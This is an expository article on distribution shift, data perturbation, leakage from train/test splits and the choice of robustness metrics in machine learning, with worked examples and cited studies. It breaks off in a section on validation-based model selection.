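# Robustness to distribution shift and data perturbation in machine learning pipelines

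## What distribution shift and data perturbation are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learns from and the data it receives in use. Data perturbation is a change to individual inputs, such as noise in a photograph, a typing error in a sentence, or an alteration designed to make the model fail. Both tend to raise error rates, and ordinary testing does not guarantee performance under either. A model is robust to a given change if its accuracy holds up under that change. Robustness to one change, such as blur, does not imply robustness to another, such as data from a new hospital.

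### Learning from examples

Most of the systems at issue come out of supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each a pair of an input x (a photograph, a blood sample, an email) and a label y (cat, diseased, spam), and wants a function f that predicts the label of inputs nobody has labelled yet. A loss function scores each prediction, in the simplest case with 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. What the developer cares about is the risk, the expected loss over the whole population of possible examples. Nobody has the whole population, so training minimises the average loss over the n examples at hand:

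empirical risk = (1/n) · [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is what people mean by ordinary training.

A prediction rule can have low empirical risk by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares training to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate has taken one trial shot. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them probably will and will be picked. The archers stand for candidate prediction rules, and the trial shots for their predictions on the training data. At the extreme, a rule can memorise every training example and look up the answers, which gives it zero training error but no basis for predicting the output for a new input.

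The standard remedy is the train/test split. The developer sets part of the data aside, trains the model on the rest, and measures the error on the held-out part.

### What the i.i.d. assumption buys

Interpreting that test error requires an assumption about where the examples come from, usually that all examples, in training and in use, are independent draws from one fixed distribution p(x, y). Such examples are called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means, for instance, that a test set can't include fifty photographs of the same dog and count them as fifty separate pieces of evidence. Identical distribution means that the test set and future examples come from the same source.

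Under that assumption the test error comes with a warranty, which Wassily Hoeffding's inequality of 1963 supplies. For a fixed model and n test examples,

P(|measured error − true error| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, t is √(3.689 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. So if a model gets 8% of 10,000 test examples wrong, its true error lies between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, with 95% confidence.

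The formula does not depend on the model's size or design, or on the shape of the distribution. But halving the margin takes four times as many examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives roughly 15,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point, using a form of the inequality that guards against error in only one direction. The two-sided form above needs about 18,400.

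The guarantee also weakens when a team tests several models on the same examples. For M models, Chan (2020) gives the bound in *Lecture 25 Generalization* as 2M · exp(−2nt²). At n = 10,000, the margin grows from 1.4 points for one model to about 1.8 for twenty. The bound holds only if the team fixed all the models before looking at any test result. Once one model's score influences the design of the next, information has leaked from the test set, and the calculation no longer applies as it stands.

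A careful team can manage those problems. The condition about the source is harder, because no amount of care with the test set helps. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the risk on a deployment distribution Q as the risk on the training distribution P plus an extra term for the change in distribution. Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the risk on P. A million test scans from the wrong hospital would pin down the error at that hospital to within 0.14 percentage points, but would not bound the error at the hospital where the model is used.

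### Which part of the distribution changes

The distribution p(x, y) assigns a probability to every combination of input and label, and it factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

Here p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the label. The common names for shifts depend on which factor changes and which stays the same.

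**Covariate shift** changes p(x) but not p(y|x). (Statisticians call the inputs covariates.) *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then applied to cartoons of them. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a picture of a cat is still labeled "cat".

**Label shift** changes p(y) but leaves p(x|y) the same. For example, if a model predicts influenza from symptoms, more patients have influenza in winter, but it causes the same symptoms as in summer. If fever occurs in 80% of influenza patients and 10% of everyone else (invented numbers), a feverish patient has a 30% probability of influenza when 5% of all patients have it, and a 77% probability when 30% do. A model trained in summer, when influenza is rare, will therefore miss many cases in winter.

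**Concept shift** is a change in p(y|x), so the correct answer to the same input changes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which team Messi plays for. A language model whose training data stop before 2023 may still favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* suggests using cause and effect to choose between covariate shift and label shift. The natural assumption is covariate shift if the input causes the label, and label shift if the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. But several factors can change at once in real data, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that critics find pure covariate shift and pure label shift insufficient for common tasks. It studies a broader assumption under which one shift follows the other, which would fit a clinic that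 gets a new scanner and sicker patients in the same year.

### New frequencies and new inputs

Shifts also differ in whether they introduce new kinds of input. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) call a shift in-support if every input from the new distribution could reasonably have come from the old one, and out-of-support if some inputs could not have.

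In their in-support example, 90% of the cats in a collection of photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and then the proportions reverse. The training data already included indoor dogs and outdoor cats, but few of them. A model that classified by setting alone would score 90% before the change and 10% after it. A test set of 10,000 images from the original collection would have confirmed the 90% accuracy to within 1.4 points. Such a decision rule is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a link between feature and label that may not hold elsewhere.

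In an example of the out-of-support case, the training photographs are taken during the day and the deployment photographs at night, so the model has never seen the lighting it meets in deployment. It may have learned features that work only in daylight, and this can't be detected from the training data.

Natural shifts usually mix examples that could reasonably have come from the original distribution with examples that could not. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues looked at sketches of the object categories in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found some realistic enough to pass for ImageNet pictures. They therefore trained a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and used its output to estimate how likely each sketch was under the original distribution. These estimates give a numerical basis for separating the two kinds of examples, although the dividing line still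 depends on the classifier.

Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends on which features the model uses. In the indoor/outdoor example, the full photograph determines the animal both before and after the change, so a model that uses the whole photograph faces covariate shift. If the model uses only the setting, and there are equal numbers of cats and dogs, the probability of "cat" given "indoors" falls from 90% to 10%, which is concept shift.

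(Correction: the first sentence of the paragraph above should read simply "The two ways of sorting shifts interact.")

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a vision model that moves from daytime to night-time images as an example of covariate shift. Covariate shift requires p(y|x) to be the same in both distributions, but the daytime distribution does not define p(y|x) for inputs that never occur in it. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift can then take arbitrary values, and that more data cannot resolve this. Their replacement pairs each region of the old data with nearby regions of the new data by minimising the total distance between paired regions (plus a term that makes the pairing unique), then compares the labels within each pair. This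 gives a definite answer even when the two distributions share no inputs, but the answer depends on the chosen distance. It will be poor if the distance puts a cat at night closer to a dog at night than to a cat at noon.

### Shift, corruption and adversarial perturbation

People use "robustness" for at least three different properties, which are easiest to distinguish by where the change comes from.

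In a natural shift, a model is applied to examples from a different distribution than its training data. For example, a tumour detector may be used at a new hospital that prepares its tissue slides differently. The new slides are unaltered images, with no "original" versions to compare them with. The relevant error is the model's average error over the new distribution.

A corruption is a non-malicious degradation of an input, such as noise, blur, compression or a typing error. The degraded input normally keeps the original's label, which makes corruptions easy to simulate. The relevant error is the average over random degradations that do not depend on the model.

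An adversarial perturbation does take account of the model. Somebody searches among all small changes δ for the one that does the most damage:

maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) over all δ no larger than ε

The limit ε keeps the altered input close to the original. A model's average error over the permitted changes can be much lower than its maximum error. For example, a model that fails on one in a hundred of the permitted changes to each image is 99% accurate against random changes, but its accuracy is zero against an attacker who can always find a change that makes it fail.

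The literature does not always separate these categories. Under the heading of adversarial training, Yang and colleagues report an experiment in which Verma and colleagues applied noise, blur and median filtering to the images given to multimodal models and found that Gaussian noise did the most harm. All three changes are corruptions by the definitions above. Some real cases are hard to classify. When a traffic camera's lens wears out and slowly blurs every picture, the change is both a corruption and a natural shift. Spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter are adversaries, but they don't need to keep their changes small. Still, evidence of robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to another. Zhao makes this point about proofs of robustness, which may assume a particular kind of attacker that natural shift need not resemble.

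### Why every method needs an assumption

No training method can withstand every distribution shift. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a case in which the inputs stay the same, but the correct label for every cat becomes "dog" and for every dog becomes "cat". Without labels from the new distribution, nobody can tell this case from one in which nothing changed, and a model that is right in one is wrong in the other.

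Zhao's version of the argument is harder to dismiss than the example of cats turning into dogs. Suppose a set A of inputs, such as photographs taken at night, never occurs in training but does occur in deployment. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, which agree on everything outside A but assign opposite labels inside it. The training data are the same in both worlds, so the method produces the same model, and each of its predictions on A is right in one world and wrong in the other. As fractions of all deployment inputs, the errors on A in the two worlds therefore add up to A's share of deployment. If 40% of deployment photographs are taken at night, the model errs on at least 20% of all deployment photographs in at least one of the worlds.

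What would rule out the bad world? Theorists of domain adaptation, the study of moving a model from a source distribution to a target distribution, have an upper bound that names the ingredients:

target error ≤ source error + ½ · d + λ*

The term d measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on where classifiers of the chosen type disagree with one another. The term λ* is the lowest combined source and target error that any single classifier of that type can reach. When the labels are swapped, d is zero because the inputs have not changed, but every classifier's two errors add up to 1. So λ* is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. Unlabelled target data can help to estimate d but not λ*, which depends on the target labels.

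Assuming covariate shift is not enough to guarantee that a model will adapt to a new distribution. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), a learner with no target labels needs both a small divergence d between the source and target input distributions and a small λ*, the lowest combined error that a single model in its class can achieve on the two domains. Covariate shift with only one of these conditions is not sufficient. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, David, Lu and colleagues (2010) found pairs of tasks that look the same in the training data, but where reweighting the examples greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other.

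Zhao treats these theorems as a reason to state the assumption and check it, and I agree that they don't make the problem hopeless. One can assume that the labelling rule is stable, or that some causal mechanism stays the same while its surroundings vary. One can also let the system decline to answer. In testable learning, a recent approach, the learner compares unlabelled target data with the source data and may reject the target data. Each option needs data that could expose a false assumption, which is why Zhao calls data collection "part of the theorem".

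### Where the decisions fall in a pipeline

The pipeline starts with data collection, which involves deciding which sources to include. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The startup lost a lot of money, and conventional corrections would probably not have fixed the problem.

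The team next decides whether to measure average accuracy or worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subset where the model does worst), which can change which model it keeps. It then decides whether to add data sources or give rare groups more weight, which corruptions to imitate in augmented copies of the training examples, and how large a worst-case perturbation to train against. If the system is supposed to flag unfamiliar inputs, someone has to choose the abnormal examples it learns from. A team that starts from a pre-trained model, one already trained on broad data, inherits the coverage and gaps of that data and decides how much further training to do.

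After a model is released, the decisions are about monitoring and updating it, and the model may already be changing its own inputs. Suppose a lender finds that applicants who wear Oxford shoes repay loans more often than those who wear sneakers, and starts using shoes to decide which loans to approve. Soon all applicants wear Oxfords, but they are no more likely to repay than before.

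## How data collection under the i.i.d. assumption produces fragile models

Data collection can violate either part of the i.i.d. assumption. If the training data come from a different distribution than the data the model receives after release, the model may learn rules that fail on the new data. If the training examples depend on one another, they carry less information than the same number of independent examples would, and a random test split can hide this.

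### How conditions go missing

Teams usually collect data that is easy to get, often from one place and one period, rather than drawing a random sample from the population they intend to serve.

Convenience sampling leaves out whatever is hard to collect. In *The Robustness Problem*, a 2020 talk, Gilmer gives the example of a medical model trained on high-quality images taken in controlled settings and then used on images from phone cameras. Clinics would normally retake blurred or badly lit pictures, so the training set contains few of them, but phone users will send them in.

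A single source can also create spurious correlations. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department. Images from the portable machine then go with disease, and a model can predict disease partly from the look of the machine's images. The rule fails at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. (Combining hospitals removes the link only if the second hospital doesn't have the same habit.)

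Data collected over a fixed period misses whatever changes later. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) compared testing models on randomly chosen rows with testing them on later rows. For credit-card fraud, where patterns evolve, the random test gave a higher AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The difference was 0.12 in a sample of 20,000 rows, but only 0.013 in the full data.

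A condition can also be present in the data and still have almost no effect on training or test results. Suppose one training example in a thousand is a night-time photograph, and a model gets all of those wrong. This lowers its accuracy on an i.i.d. test by 0.1 percentage points. With 10,000 test examples and a 10% error rate, the usual margin of error is about 0.6 points (Hoeffding's more cautious bound gave 1.4), so the drop would go unnoticed. The failure adds about as little to the training error, so correcting it would barely improve the objective that ERM minimizes. If night-time photographs make up 20% of the data in deployment, the same failure lowers accuracy by 20 points.

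### A worked example of a shortcut

In the earlier example with equal numbers of cats and dogs, the setting (indoors or outdoors) indicates the right animal in 90% of the training photographs but only 10% after the reversal. We now add a second cue, the animal's shape as far as the model can detect it, which indicates the right animal in 85% of photographs both before and after the reversal. We assume the two cues fail independently.

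| Which cue points to the right animal | Share of photographs in training | Share after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| Setting only | 13.5% | 1.5% |
| Shape only | 8.5% | 76.5% |
| Neither | 1.5% | 13.5% |

The choice between setting and shape affects a prediction only when the two cues disagree. The setting alone is right in 13.5% of training photographs and the shape alone in 8.5%, so a model that minimises its average training error always predicts from the setting. It scores 90% on an i.i.d. test and 10% after the reversal. A model that used only shape would score 85% on both.

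The setting model scores five points higher than the shape model on the i.i.d. test, and a larger test set would only make the team more confident in choosing it. But the shape model is better once the setting's reliability drops below 85%, even without a full reversal.

In this example, ERM prefers the shortcut because it is the most accurate rule available on the training data. But ERM also relies on backgrounds when shape alone would classify every training image correctly. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using the example of cows that mostly stand on grass and camels that mostly stand on sand. Their proofs cover linear classifiers, which add up a weighted score for each cue.

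One cause of this fragility is how gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the weights. At the start, all examples have about the same loss, so each weight moves in proportion to how often its cue agrees with the label minus how often it disagrees. If shape is always right and background is right 90% of the time, the background weight initially grows 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 times as fast as the shape weight. Later steps can correct this, but they shrink as the loss falls. The background's influence relative to shape declines only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so going from t = 1,000 to t = 1,000,000 only halves it.

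Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks in an experiment. They made two versions of each image, one with an added cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that contradicted it. They then copied the agreeing versions until there were ten for every contradicting one. The copies contained no new information, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the added cue.

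The other cause involves the size of the weights. Given enough time, gradient descent on a linear classifier favours the rule that separates the training classes with the smallest weights. Separating many images by shape takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a larger set includes more difficult images. The classifier can keep its weights small by using the background for most images and shape only for the few cows on sand and camels on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues give this explanation for an experiment in which they added a line to small photographs from ten classes and linked its colour to the class only during training. The accuracy of a standard image network fell by 10 points or more when the link no longer held. Clearer pictures of the animals would therefore not be enough to prevent shortcuts if most of the cows still stood on grass.

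### Underspecification

An i.i.d. test may also not distinguish a robust model from a fragile one. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently after release.

In a small version of the cow example, let the shape cue be +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and the background cue be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Model A uses only the shape cue, while model B adds 0.8 times the background cue to it. For a cow on sand, model B's score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is still positive and therefore correct. Both models are right on every possible image of this kind, so no i.i.d. test, however large, can distinguish them.

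Now suppose a new camera renders colours more vividly, and the background cue doubles to ±2. Model B's score for a cow on sand becomes 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so it classifies the cow as a camel. If a tenth of the animals stand on the unusual background, model A is still 100% accurate and model B is 90% accurate. Where all the cows stand on sand and all the camels on grass, model B misclassifies every animal.

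Choices that look harmless, such as how long to train, can affect which model a team ends up with. To tell the possible models apart, the team has to test on inputs that the original dataset lacks, such as images with deliberately changed backgrounds.

### Repeating the ImageNet collection

Even a deliberate attempt to collect the same kind of data twice can fail. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by following the original collection protocol. Roth reports that accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points for every model. Sampling error can't explain a drop that large in test sets with thousands of images.

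Researchers disagree about why scores dropped on the new test set. Roth takes the drop as evidence that years of repeated use had inflated scores on the old one. Recht and colleagues concluded otherwise, because models that did better on the old test set had at least as large an advantage on the new one. That advantage should have shrunk if the field had merely been tuning its models to the old images. Recht and colleagues suspected instead that the new images were slightly harder. This explanation fits the pattern better, and it implies that a small, unintended difference in data collection lowered every model's score by more than ten points.

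### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found many spurious correlations in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The correlations remained even though these models learn from far broader data than the models in the ImageNet replication, which learned one task from one dataset.

They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly, out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that seemed to come from a misleading feature, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny scene. They generated ten images with the feature and ten without it for each error, and kept the 124 cases where the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

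On the original 124 questions, the best of 15 models scored 37.9%, while guessing would score 40.7%. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because GPT-4o had already failed every question and models tend to make similar mistakes. The generated images are better evidence, at least for models that played no part in choosing them. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 51.5% on images with the misleading feature and 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Newer models have since replaced all 15, which date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

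Prompting GPT-4o to describe possible misleading features and then ignore them raised its score on the original questions from 16% to 42%. Fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on generated images produced a larger gain, from 35.2% to 78.4%, even though the test used types of shortcut that were not in the fine-tuning data. But the model's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%.

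Yang and colleagues suggest that part of the models' accuracy on ordinary questions comes from shortcuts, which is plausible because shortcuts, by definition, usually give the right answer. But a model fine-tuned only on questions whose obvious answer is wrong may also simply learn to avoid obvious answers. When the team mixed ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data, Qwen kept more of its accuracy on ordinary questions (74.5%) and gained less on the misleading ones (64.8%), as both explanations predict.

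### What fifty images of one patient are worth

The problems described so far come from assuming that data are identically distributed. The independence assumption fails when a dataset contains groups of related records, such as many images of each patient.

Suppose a test set has k patients with m images each, so n = km images in all. Score each image 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let σ² be the variance of that score. Let r be the correlation between the scores of two images of the same patient, and assume that different patients are independent. The variance of one patient's total number of errors is then

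mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1)r]

The first term on the left comes from the m individual images, and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Adding up k patients and dividing by n² gives the variance of the measured error rate:

(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the images were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent images that would give an equally precise estimate.

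With 100 patients, 50 images each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5. The effective sample size is therefore 5,000/25.5, or about 196 independent images. If the model's error rate is 10%, a 95% confidence interval that ignores the grouping is about ±0.8 percentage points, and the correct one is about ±4.2. Adding more images of the same patients hardly helps, because the effective sample size approaches k/r, which is 200 here, as the number of images per patient, m, grows. One image from each of 200 new patients would give about the same precision as a million images of the original 100.

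Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) use a stricter rule in *Model validation in machine learning*. They count 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people as 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. The design-effect formula gives the same count for these segments with r = 1. With r = 0.5, they would count as about 57 units, but r is hard to estimate from 30 people, so the stricter count is a sensible default.

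The effect can be much larger in practice. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) uses data from 120 software projects to estimate how 15 features of a line of code affect how long it survives. Allowing for correlation within each project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide, so the design effect, which is the square of that ratio, ranged from about 6 to 360. Nine of the 15 features had looked statistically significant only because the calculation treated lines as independent. For one of them, whether the programmer added the line at night, the p-value rose from below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 0.22.

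The scores from cross-validation aren't independent either, because their training sets overlap. Five-fold cross-validation divides the data into five parts (folds) and tests on each in turn after training on the other four, so any two training sets share three quarters of their examples. Roth checked the usual 95% confidence intervals on more than 1,800 datasets and found that they contained the score on separate held-out data only about 55% of the time. Intervals based on the full spread of the fold scores, without the usual division by the square root of the number of folds, contained it about 87% of the time.

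### Related records on both sides of a split

Randomly splitting related records does more damage than wide error bars, because it biases the estimate itself. Suppose a team assigns each of those 5,000 images to the training set with probability 80% and to the test set otherwise. For any test image, the chance that none of the patient's other 49 images is in the training set is 0.2⁴⁹, which is less than one in 10³⁴. Even with only five images per patient, it is one in 625. Almost every test patient is therefore also a training patient, and a model can score well by recognising the patient and repeating the diagnosis.

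This is a form of leakage, in which a model benefits during testing from information it won't have in use. Two studies from 2026 measured its effect by changing only how the data was split.

Gurov trained models to predict how soon a line of code would be removed, using only what was known when the line was written. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that a model puts in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Gurov put each file entirely in either the training set or the test set, concordance was 0.83. It fell to about 0.75 when all lines from the same commit (a batch of changes saved at once) or the same directory had to stay in the same set. Training on the past and testing on the following half-year gave 0.72. Within individual projects, where differences in how much code projects delete can't raise the score, concordance was 0.71 with the split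 by file and 0.61 with the split by time.

The leakage occurred because lines had related outcomes. Programmers add lines in batches and often delete them that way too, and a single commit can touch many files. The usual explanation for this kind of leakage does not apply, since none of the features contained information from the future. Keeping lines that disappeared together on the same side of the split reduced concordance only to 0.77, so most of the inflation came from lines that had been added together.

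This is a preprint by a single author and covers one programming language, but a second sample of about two million lines showed the same pattern. The leak was smaller when the task was to predict small local edits, which depend less on what happens to a whole module. For that task, the drop from the file split to the forward test was only about 0.06.

In the peptide study in *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) predicted how well each of 11,059 peptides (short chains of amino acids) stops the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. Many peptides are slight variants of one another, because evolution and laboratories both make new peptides by slightly modifying existing ones. The team trained a linear model and a small neural network under three kinds of data split, with training sets of matched size, and repeated everything ten times. They scored the models by the correlation between predicted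 and measured potency.

| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Clusters from a standard tool, which misses some similar pairs | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd, which removes nearly all pairs above 50% identity | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network looked clearly better than the linear model under the random split, but had no advantage under the strictest split. Leakage can therefore affect which model a team chooses, as well as how good that model looks. More flexible models can memorise more. Roth saw the same tendency among six algorithms after copying test rows into the training data. Naive Bayes, a very constrained method, gained least, and unrestricted decision trees gained most.

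A breakdown of one random split supports the explanation. The network's correlation was 0.729 on test peptides at least 80% identical to some training peptide, and 0.498 on those at most 50% identical to any training peptide. The first group had 1,494 peptides and the second had only 231, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on peptides similar to the training data.

### How common the problem is

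Those two datasets contain many related records, and Lavertu and colleagues chose theirs for that reason. Roth's study of 2,047 ordinary tabular datasets gives a broader view, but it is weakest on the kinds of leakage discussed here.

Roth's most reassuring finding is that computing averages for rescaling, or similar statistics, on the full dataset before splitting it raised AUC by less than 0.005, although textbooks warn against doing this. Picking the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking one at random. Part of that gain is legitimate, since some configurations really are better. Roth estimated that noise accounted for about 90% of the gain in datasets of typical size (around 1,900 rows), but only about 8% in datasets of 100,000 rows.

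For splits that ignore time, the average inflation was 0.023 across 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, though in six of them random splitting did not inflate the score at all. As a check, Roth ran the same comparison on 92 datasets of currency prices, where past patterns should be of no use, and found a difference of −0.006. For splits that ignore groups, the inflation was 0.01 on the single dataset tested, which covered clicks on advertisements. Identity columns are usually removed from public datasets before upload, so nobody can tell which rows belong to the same patient or customer, or whether a random split leaks. The study is therefore not evidence that group leakage is rare or small.

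### When a random split is right

A random split correctly measures how well a model will do on more examples from the same collection, though this is a narrow question. Gilmer therefore goes too far in slides calling the i.i.d. assumption "The Biggest Lie in Machine Learning" and concluding that the field needs to drop it.

Splitting data at random into training and test sets is sometimes adequate. Suppose an archive holds a million scanned forms, and staff label 10,000 of them, chosen at random, so that a model can label the rest. Random selection makes the i.i.d. assumption true. The archive may contain fifty forms from each person, but the unlabelled forms include the same people, so it is realistic for them to appear in both the training and test sets. Roth also considers random splits adequate for typical benchmark data with no real change over time.

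An i.i.d. test also helps diagnose poor performance. If a model does badly on new examples from its own training source, the team has a learning problem to fix before addressing shift. If it does well there and badly elsewhere, the difference measures how much the shift lowers performance.

The strictest split does not always give the most accurate estimate of real performance. Gurov got the lowest scores by testing on entirely new software projects, but that is the wrong test for a tool that will be used on the projects it was trained on. Similarly, Lavertu and colleagues claim that their split probably gives the most faithful estimate, which is true if chemists will use the model on new families of peptides. The estimate is too pessimistic for chemists who make small changes to known peptides.

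### Matching the split to the intended use

Baygin and colleagues rightly establish what kind of unit will be new when the model is in use before choosing how to split the data. The data from each unit of that kind must then go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set.

| What will be new in use | What to hold out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More records from the same collection | Random records | Labelling the rest of an archive |
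| A new session with a known person | Whole sessions | A brain-signal device calibrated to its owner |
| A new person | All records of a person | Both eyes of a patient in an eye-scan dataset |
| A new site or device | All records from a site | A hospital that supplied no training data |
| A later period | Everything after a cutoff date | Fraud detection |
| A new family of molecules | Clusters of similar molecules | The peptide study |

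Several rows can apply at once. For example, a model for next year's patients needs a test set that comes from a later period than the training data and includes none of the same people.

Similar examples in the training and test sets are harder to handle than identical ones, because someone has to decide how much similarity to allow. Lavertu and colleagues recommend basing this threshold on how the model will be used. The team samples inputs the model will receive in use and measures how far each one is from its nearest training example. It then sets the threshold so that the distances between test and training examples have about the same distribution. If users' peptides are typically 70% identical to something in the training set, a test that allows at most 50% identity is harder than predicting for those users' peptides.

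Holding out larger units, such as whole hospitals, leaves fewer of them to test on. A dataset from five hospitals might have 50,000 images, but it gives only five measurements of performance at an unseen hospital, so their average is very uncertain. Repeating a random split a hundred times produces a much steadier number, but as Baygin and colleagues point out, the model is still being tested on people it has already seen. Time-based tests need several cutoffs for a similar reason. Gurov's forward concordance for removals ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cutoffs, depending on which projects happened to be deleting code, so a team that tried only the best cutoff would have greatly overestimated performance at some of the others.

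Baygin and colleagues also require every step that learns from data, including rescaling and feature selection, to use only the training set. Roth's measurements suggest that rescaling on the full data does little harm, but selecting features on the full data added an average of 0.018 to AUC in datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Standard software can restrict all these steps to the training set, so there is little reason to make exceptions.

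A test set split from the collected data cannot include conditions missing from that data, so a team needs data from another hospital to know how its model will perform there.

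## How the choice of metric changes which model looks robust

Even with test data from another hospital, the team has to summarise thousands of right and wrong predictions in a few metrics, and the model that does best on one metric may not do best on another.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of all test examples that a model gets right. If group g makes up a fraction w of the test set and the model's accuracy on it is acc, then

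average accuracy = w₁ · acc₁ + … + w_G · acc_G

worst-group accuracy = the smallest of acc₁, …, acc_G

Here are two models tested on data with a 95/5 split between two groups (invented numbers):

| | Group 1 (95% of examples) | Group 2 (5%) | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 50% | 93.7% | 50% |
| Model B | 92% | 85% | 91.7% | 85% |

A team that selects by average accuracy will keep model A, even though A is no better than chance on group 2 if the task is binary. A's 35-point deficit on group 2 lowers its average accuracy by 1.75 points, while its 4-point lead on group 1 raises it by 3.8.

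This ranking depends on the mix of groups in the test set, which may be different in use. Once group 2 makes up more than about 10% of the data, B has the better average too. B's accuracy stays between 85% and 92% whatever the mix, while A's can fall to 50%. In general, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that minimising the loss on the worst group is the same as minimising the loss under the least favourable mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy therefore guarantees a minimum accuracy when a shift changes only how common each group is, but not when the examples within a group change or the model fails on a group that nobody listed.

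Giving every group equal weight is a compromise between the two measures. *Where Detectors Fail* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses equal weights for fake-news detection. Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts on nine subjects, has 2,615 posts about society and only 236 about science, so science counts for 2.6% of average accuracy. With equal weights, it counts for a ninth. Two existing detectors did well on the subjects with plenty of data and much worse on science and military news, a gap the ordinary average would barely reflect.

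Averaging over datasets causes a similar problem. Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Without group labels, ordinary training (ERM) reached an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9%. GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, had to treat each class as a group and reached 64.5%. But 60% of that 4.6-point gain comes from one dataset of chest X-rays, CheXpert, where worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 74.7%. GroupDRO did slightly worse than ERM on five of the 12 datasets.

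### The cost of a better worst group

Worst-group accuracy measures how many members of a group a model classifies correctly. It does not measure how often the model is right when it predicts a given class, which is called precision. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the groups are simply the ill and the healthy:

| | Ill patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Worst group | Average accuracy | Precision for "ill" |
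|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 30 of 50 | 931 of 950 | 60% | 96.1% | 61% |
| Model D | 45 of 50 | 855 of 950 | 90% | 90.0% | 32% |

Model D is far better on the worst group, but two thirds of its alarms are false. Finding 15 more ill patients may justify 95 false alarms if a cheap second test follows each alarm, but not if surgery does.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern among the models they trained. On the datasets they plotted, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision, and the relationship was nearly linear. They call this a fundamental trade-off. Some of it is probably arithmetic, as in the example, where a modest loss of accuracy on a large healthy group produces more false alarms than there are ill patients to find. A model with better features could improve on both measures, so the trade-off describes currently available models. Still,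 when a paper reports only worst-group accuracy, the result may reflect a changed decision threshold.

### Choosing a model with the wrong validation set

Metrics also affect which model is tested. A team usually tries several settings, saves its model at several points during training, and keeps the version that scores best on a validation set, data held back for this choice.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the rule for stopping training matters when the groups are unlabelled. For each rule, they compared the worst-group test accuracy of the chosen model version with that of the best version available.

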